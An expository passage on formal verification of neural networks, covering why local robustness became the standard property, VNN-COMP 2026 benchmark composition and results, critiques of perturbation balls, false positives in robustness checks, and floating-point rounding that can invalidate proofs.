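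The spread of ReLU networks made proof more practical than it had been for Scheibler and colleagues, whose network used a smooth activation function. Katz and colleagues built their method, Reluplex, around ReLUs. But ReLUs make verification easier for aircraft controllers as much as for image classifiers, and Reluplex's main test was on a controller. The spread of ReLUs helps explain why stronger verifiers appeared around 2017, but has little bearing on what people used those verifiers for.

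The most serious rival explanation for the turn to local robustness is the success of image classifiers. Once networks could recognise objects about as well as people, engineers wanted to use them. These networks have no formal specification, so anyone who wants to prove something about one will probably ask how it classifies images close to a labelled image, even if they have never heard of adversarial examples. The Intel researcher suggested local safety for classifiers by roughly this reasoning, but the same post mentions adversarial examples, so the two influences are hard to separate even here.

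The attacks are most useful for explaining the particular form that the property took. The limit of a few brightness levels on every pixel and the use of distance to the nearest change of label as a measure of quality both come from the literature on attacks, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. A general wish for steady behaviour does not lead to either. Without adversarial examples, researchers would probably still have verified ReLU networks in 2017, starting with ACAS Xu, but they might have come to neighbourhoods of images more slowly and defined them more loosely.

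### What the benchmarks ask for in 2026

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers is a rough measure of what the field works on now. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related problems, and describe what they want proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, compared with 25 benchmarks in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The 2026 benchmarks divide as follows, based on their proposers' descriptions.

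| What the benchmark is about | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Problems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, including close variants | 10 | 11 | 2,227 |
| Control | 4 | 4 | 338 |
| Other properties, or a mixture | 8 | 8 | 658 |
| No description | 3 | 7 | 395 |

Local robustness is the largest group, with over a third of the benchmarks and 62% of the problems. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies almost half of those problems. Without it, local robustness makes up 45% of the remaining problems. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same class.

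The count also depends on how strictly one defines the property. Only seven of the eleven benchmarks test whether an image keeps its label under small changes to its pixels, and they contain 903 problems, a quarter of the total. The other four also use a neighbourhood, but they change what it contains or what must stay the same. One of these is safeNLP. Of the other three, one covers tiny camera movements, one covers images distorted by a second network, and one requires an object detector to keep finding the same object.

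ACAS Xu is still among the control benchmarks. It has 186 problems, because four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Entrants now get 116 seconds per problem. The other control benchmarks cover the stability of a small drone, an aircraft that taxis by camera, and certificates that a control system will stay safe. The proposers of the certificates point out that most existing benchmarks cover only small regions around data samples or part of the range of possible states, whereas a certificate has to hold everywhere.

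At least three of the benchmarks without a description also belong with control, judging by their names. One is about adaptive cruise control and two are variants of ACAS Xu. With these included, control has seven benchmarks and 488 problems, or 13% of the total.

The remaining benchmarks have little in common with either group. In one, the verifier must bound how badly a network's plan for a power grid can violate the grid's physical limits. In another, the verifier must check that a larger input to a network that helps run a database never produces a smaller output. A third uses a network from the aerospace company Collins that estimates how long an aircraft part will last, and it combines robustness with monotonicity and limits on the estimate. Two others exist only to catch faulty verifiers.

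These proportions partly reflect which properties were easy to write down. Until 2026 the competition used a file format that suited robustness well, because a robustness problem needs only a range for each input and a comparison between class scores. The format could not express a relation between inputs and outputs, or a property that involves several runs of a network. To work around this, the taxiing benchmark includes an added connection that copies the network's inputs to its outputs, and the power-grid benchmark builds the physics into the network itself. Properties that did not fit the format needed this kind of extra work or had to be left out, which may have helped to keep local robustness the standard query long after the first attacks.

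A new version of the format, released in 2026, removes these limits. Four benchmarks use only the new version, including the three new ones about control. A benchmark enters the competition's main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The main track includes all eleven robustness benchmarks but none of the four that use only the new format.

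## What a proof of local robustness is worth

Local robustness appeals to verification researchers because they can specify it without defining a cat or a 7. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers use small balls around an image because human observers agree that every point in a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The formula also works for any classifier, whether it sorts digits, malware or sentences.

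*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits a robustness specification into the set of inputs that may occur, a limit on their distance from the original input, and the behaviour that counts as a failure. Local robustness usually uses the simplest choice for each. Any input is allowed, the limit is an L∞ or L2 ball, and a changed label is a failure. Most objections to local robustness concern one of these choices.

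### Images nobody has seen yet

A proof covers the ball around one image, but a classifier in use will receive new images. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the inputs near which the label should stay the same.

A statistical reply is that, when a verifier checks every image in a test set, the share it proves robust estimates the share it could prove robust among future images from the same source. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of 10,000 test images at an L∞ distance of 2/255 for a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to verify. With that many images, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. But the estimate doesn't prove that the network is robust on any particular future image.

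Another reply is to run the check when the image arrives. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds. Suppose an attacker has changed a clean image x into x′, at most d away, and the check proves that the network gives every image within d of x′ the same label. That includes x, so the attack didn't change the label. The check doesn't require access to x. It does require a network with a small Lipschitz constant, and it doesn't establish that the label is correct.

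### Robust and wrong

If the definition only requires the network to give nearby inputs the same label it gives the original input, a consistent mistake counts as robust, and a classifier that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust.

Comparing the network's output with the true label fixes this problem, as Tjeng and colleagues did when they measured adversarial test accuracy. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) includes the true label in its definition of local robustness, and Murray counts the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and is certified robust on. A classifier that always predicts the same class would then score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

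Provable robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy labels 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. A network of the same design trained for a distance of 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.49%. The ordinarily trained network that Salvatore and colleagues tested was right 94.78% of the time. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of over 37 percentage points between the last two networks is large.

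Certified accuracy can also mislead when the verifier runs out of time. A wider version of the 2/255 network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but α,β-CROWN left 1,433 of its images undecided after 1,000 seconds each, compared with 658 for the narrower one. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so nobody knows which is more robust.

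### The wrong shape

Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual balls "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". They expect the actual region where the class stays the same to be larger and less regular. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which people hardly notice but is a large change in any of the usual distances. At a sharp edge between black and white, the shift takes a pixel from 0 to 1, an L∞ distance more than 100 times the limit of 2/255. A picture brightened by a tenth of the scale is also far outside the ball, but the ball contains a vast number of faint noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce.

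Using a larger ball doesn't solve the problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the plain grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so at this radius it can't be both correct and robust on two images of different classes.

The best argument for verifying robustness within small perturbation balls is that it sets a minimum standard for a network. If changing each pixel by at most 2/255 changes the network's answer, the network has usually done something wrong. Even if it passes this test, it may still fail on a rotated or badly lit image.

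### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, also question whether real attackers would limit themselves to tiny changes. They looked for situations in which an attacker's altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a filter that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers who send pictures make them from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a phone that uses face recognition can show it anything.

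Gilmer and colleagues count well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. These papers only occasionally mention a real-world example. Perhaps the most common is an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well. This is a practical concern because certified networks are less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained networks.

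This is a convincing criticism of security claims. A proof of local robustness rules out one of the attacker's options, often one the attacker would not have chosen. But Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. A proof against every small change also covers accidents, such as sensor noise that stays within the limit.

### When the label ought to change

Local robustness assumes that every input in the ball belongs to the same class. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this assumption leads a verifier to report a failure that a person would not consider one. For example, α,β-CROWN may report a failure because a network classifies an altered 0 as a 6, even though the altered digit looks like a 6.

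The experiment used 1,000 images from each dataset and ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, at L∞ distances of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. It produced thousands of counterexamples, too many to inspect by eye, so a panel of other classifiers labeled them. The panel had nine classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label normally counted as acceptable if at least three classifiers assigned it for MNIST, or four for CIFAR-10. A counterexample was a false positive if the tested network's label was among the acceptable ones.

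Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. These figures match only the first network in each group at distance 0.03, where 48 of 695 MNIST counterexamples and 12 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples were false positives. Across all the networks and distances, their counts total 190 of 3,320 for MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%).

They also checked the counterexamples for those first two networks by hand. On the digits, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the panel had labeled false positives were real failures, and 44 of the 647 it had labeled real failures were false positives. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, which is inconsistent with its figure of 88.63% for real failures.) On the photographs, the corrected rate was 5.7%. The panel had missed more than half of the false positives in both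 groups.

A change of 0.03 is less than eight grey levels, which is too little to turn a 0 into a 6. In the examples Afzal and colleagues show, the original digit already resembles both. The problem seems to be more that an ambiguous digit has only one official label than that the ball is too big.

Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a more tolerant property, under which the network may give any label that the panel accepts for the original image. On the first digit network, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2%, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Nearly all of the 682 remaining counterexamples were real failures. Ambiguous digits therefore explain very little of this network's poor result, though Afzal and colleagues may be right to conclude that standard local robustness can keep a verifier from approving a trustworthy network.

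Ambiguity can also undermine the value of a proof. If the ball contains an image that clearly belongs to another class, proving that the label never changes proves that the network misclassifies that image.

### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right,

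2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A network adds up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to sabotage MNIST networks. They hid a neuron that computes a sum of this kind and used its result to switch the network to wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, went from 0.11% to 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, several of which handle their own rounding carefully. Each missed the switch in at least two of the sabotaged networks, because it had bounded the ideal network and not every way a computer might run it.

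*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes rounding differences as large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. Murray's experiments suggest that the danger is mostly theoretical for networks that nobody has sabotaged. He took three normally trained image classifiers and a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, then looked for certified inputs with a neighbour that the network labels differently when it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. He found them, but only at L2 distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, he searched among ordinary 8-bit images and found none, though this doesn't prove that there are none.

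Murray got a different result when he tampered with the MNIST network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge numbers cause rounding errors that are large compared with the real signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those Murray found an image within the certified distance that got a different label. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of tampering, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

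Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, one that exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the distance, plus a bound on how much rounding can alter the outputs anywhere in the ball. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted. It approved almost as many images as before on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the lost approvals. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that carries out the check has no such proof.

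A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), this requires knowing the order of all the operations, and existing software verifiers struggle with code on the scale of a neural network. The standard file format for exchanging networks also doesn't record enough detail.

Rounding even affects the competition's scores. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and another verifier, PyRAT, for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one problem was credited with both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because, under the rules, a counterexample whose output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but can't overturn a proof.

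### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the image classifiers that best show its reach. It won the 2026 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
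| Certified networks, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Settling all 18 VGG16 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, is real progress, because DLV had to leave most of the neighbourhood unexplored on that network. But the problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the competition report doesn't give the distances. When only one pixel can change, most ReLUs probably stay in the same phase, which makes the proof much easier. The result therefore doesn't show that a verifier can handle VGG16 at a distance of 8/255.

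The distances are clearer for the certified networks, at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. More than a third of these problems remained unsettled, even though the networks were trained to be easy to verify. However, the organisers chose many of the problems for their difficulty, and over the full test sets α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 5% of the images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems also exclude the easiest cases.

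Transformers are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the perturbation distance is only 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That would be a big advance, but the proposers had already removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a verifier that reports false proofs could go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a good reason to wait for confirmation.

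VGG16 dates from 2014, and some models are now at least seven times its size. Murray notes that recent work has applied Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters. Those models are more than 13,000 times the size of the competition's larger transformer, but the checks are not complete.

Verifiers have become much easier to build. Vibecheck came second in the competition, settling 3,108 problems on the main track to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

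### Other things to prove

Researchers can replace the ball of pixel changes with a set of variations closer to what a camera or machine will encounter. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks that do this.

| What may vary | What must hold | Problems | Proved | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far a digit is slanted | The label is right | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Camera position or angle | The label is right | 100 | 93 | 6 |
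| Requested distance of a car in a generated picture | The car appears at about that distance | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| A taxiing aircraft's position and heading | The command stays close to a simple formula | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| A drone's state | The controller keeps the drone stable | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| The state of a controlled system | A safety certificate is valid everywhere | 12 | 6 | 6 |

For the slanted digits, a second network generates the altered image, and the verifier analyzes the two networks as one. A change that would move the image far outside any small ball around the original becomes a small change to the second network's input. The proof covers only the images this network can generate, which may not include all the slanted digits that people write.

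The camera benchmark shows how hard it is to avoid defining robustness in terms of pixel values. The camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and has to consider every combination of values within those ranges. Most of those combinations match no real camera position, so a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take.

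The last three benchmarks come closer to a property of a whole system, which is the kind of property needed if Gilmer and colleagues' argument about stop signs is right. In the taxiing problem, an image generator replaces the camera, so the combined network maps the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers describing the surroundings, to a steering command. The drone problems use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the drone settles. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them, although the network has just 275 parameters.

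These proofs need a model of the world as well as a network. In the drone problem, the physics model is a small neural network trained to imitate a drone moving in two dimensions. The proof applies to a real drone only as far as that model is accurate. Zakrzewski noted the same limitation in 2001 for his simulated fuel tank.
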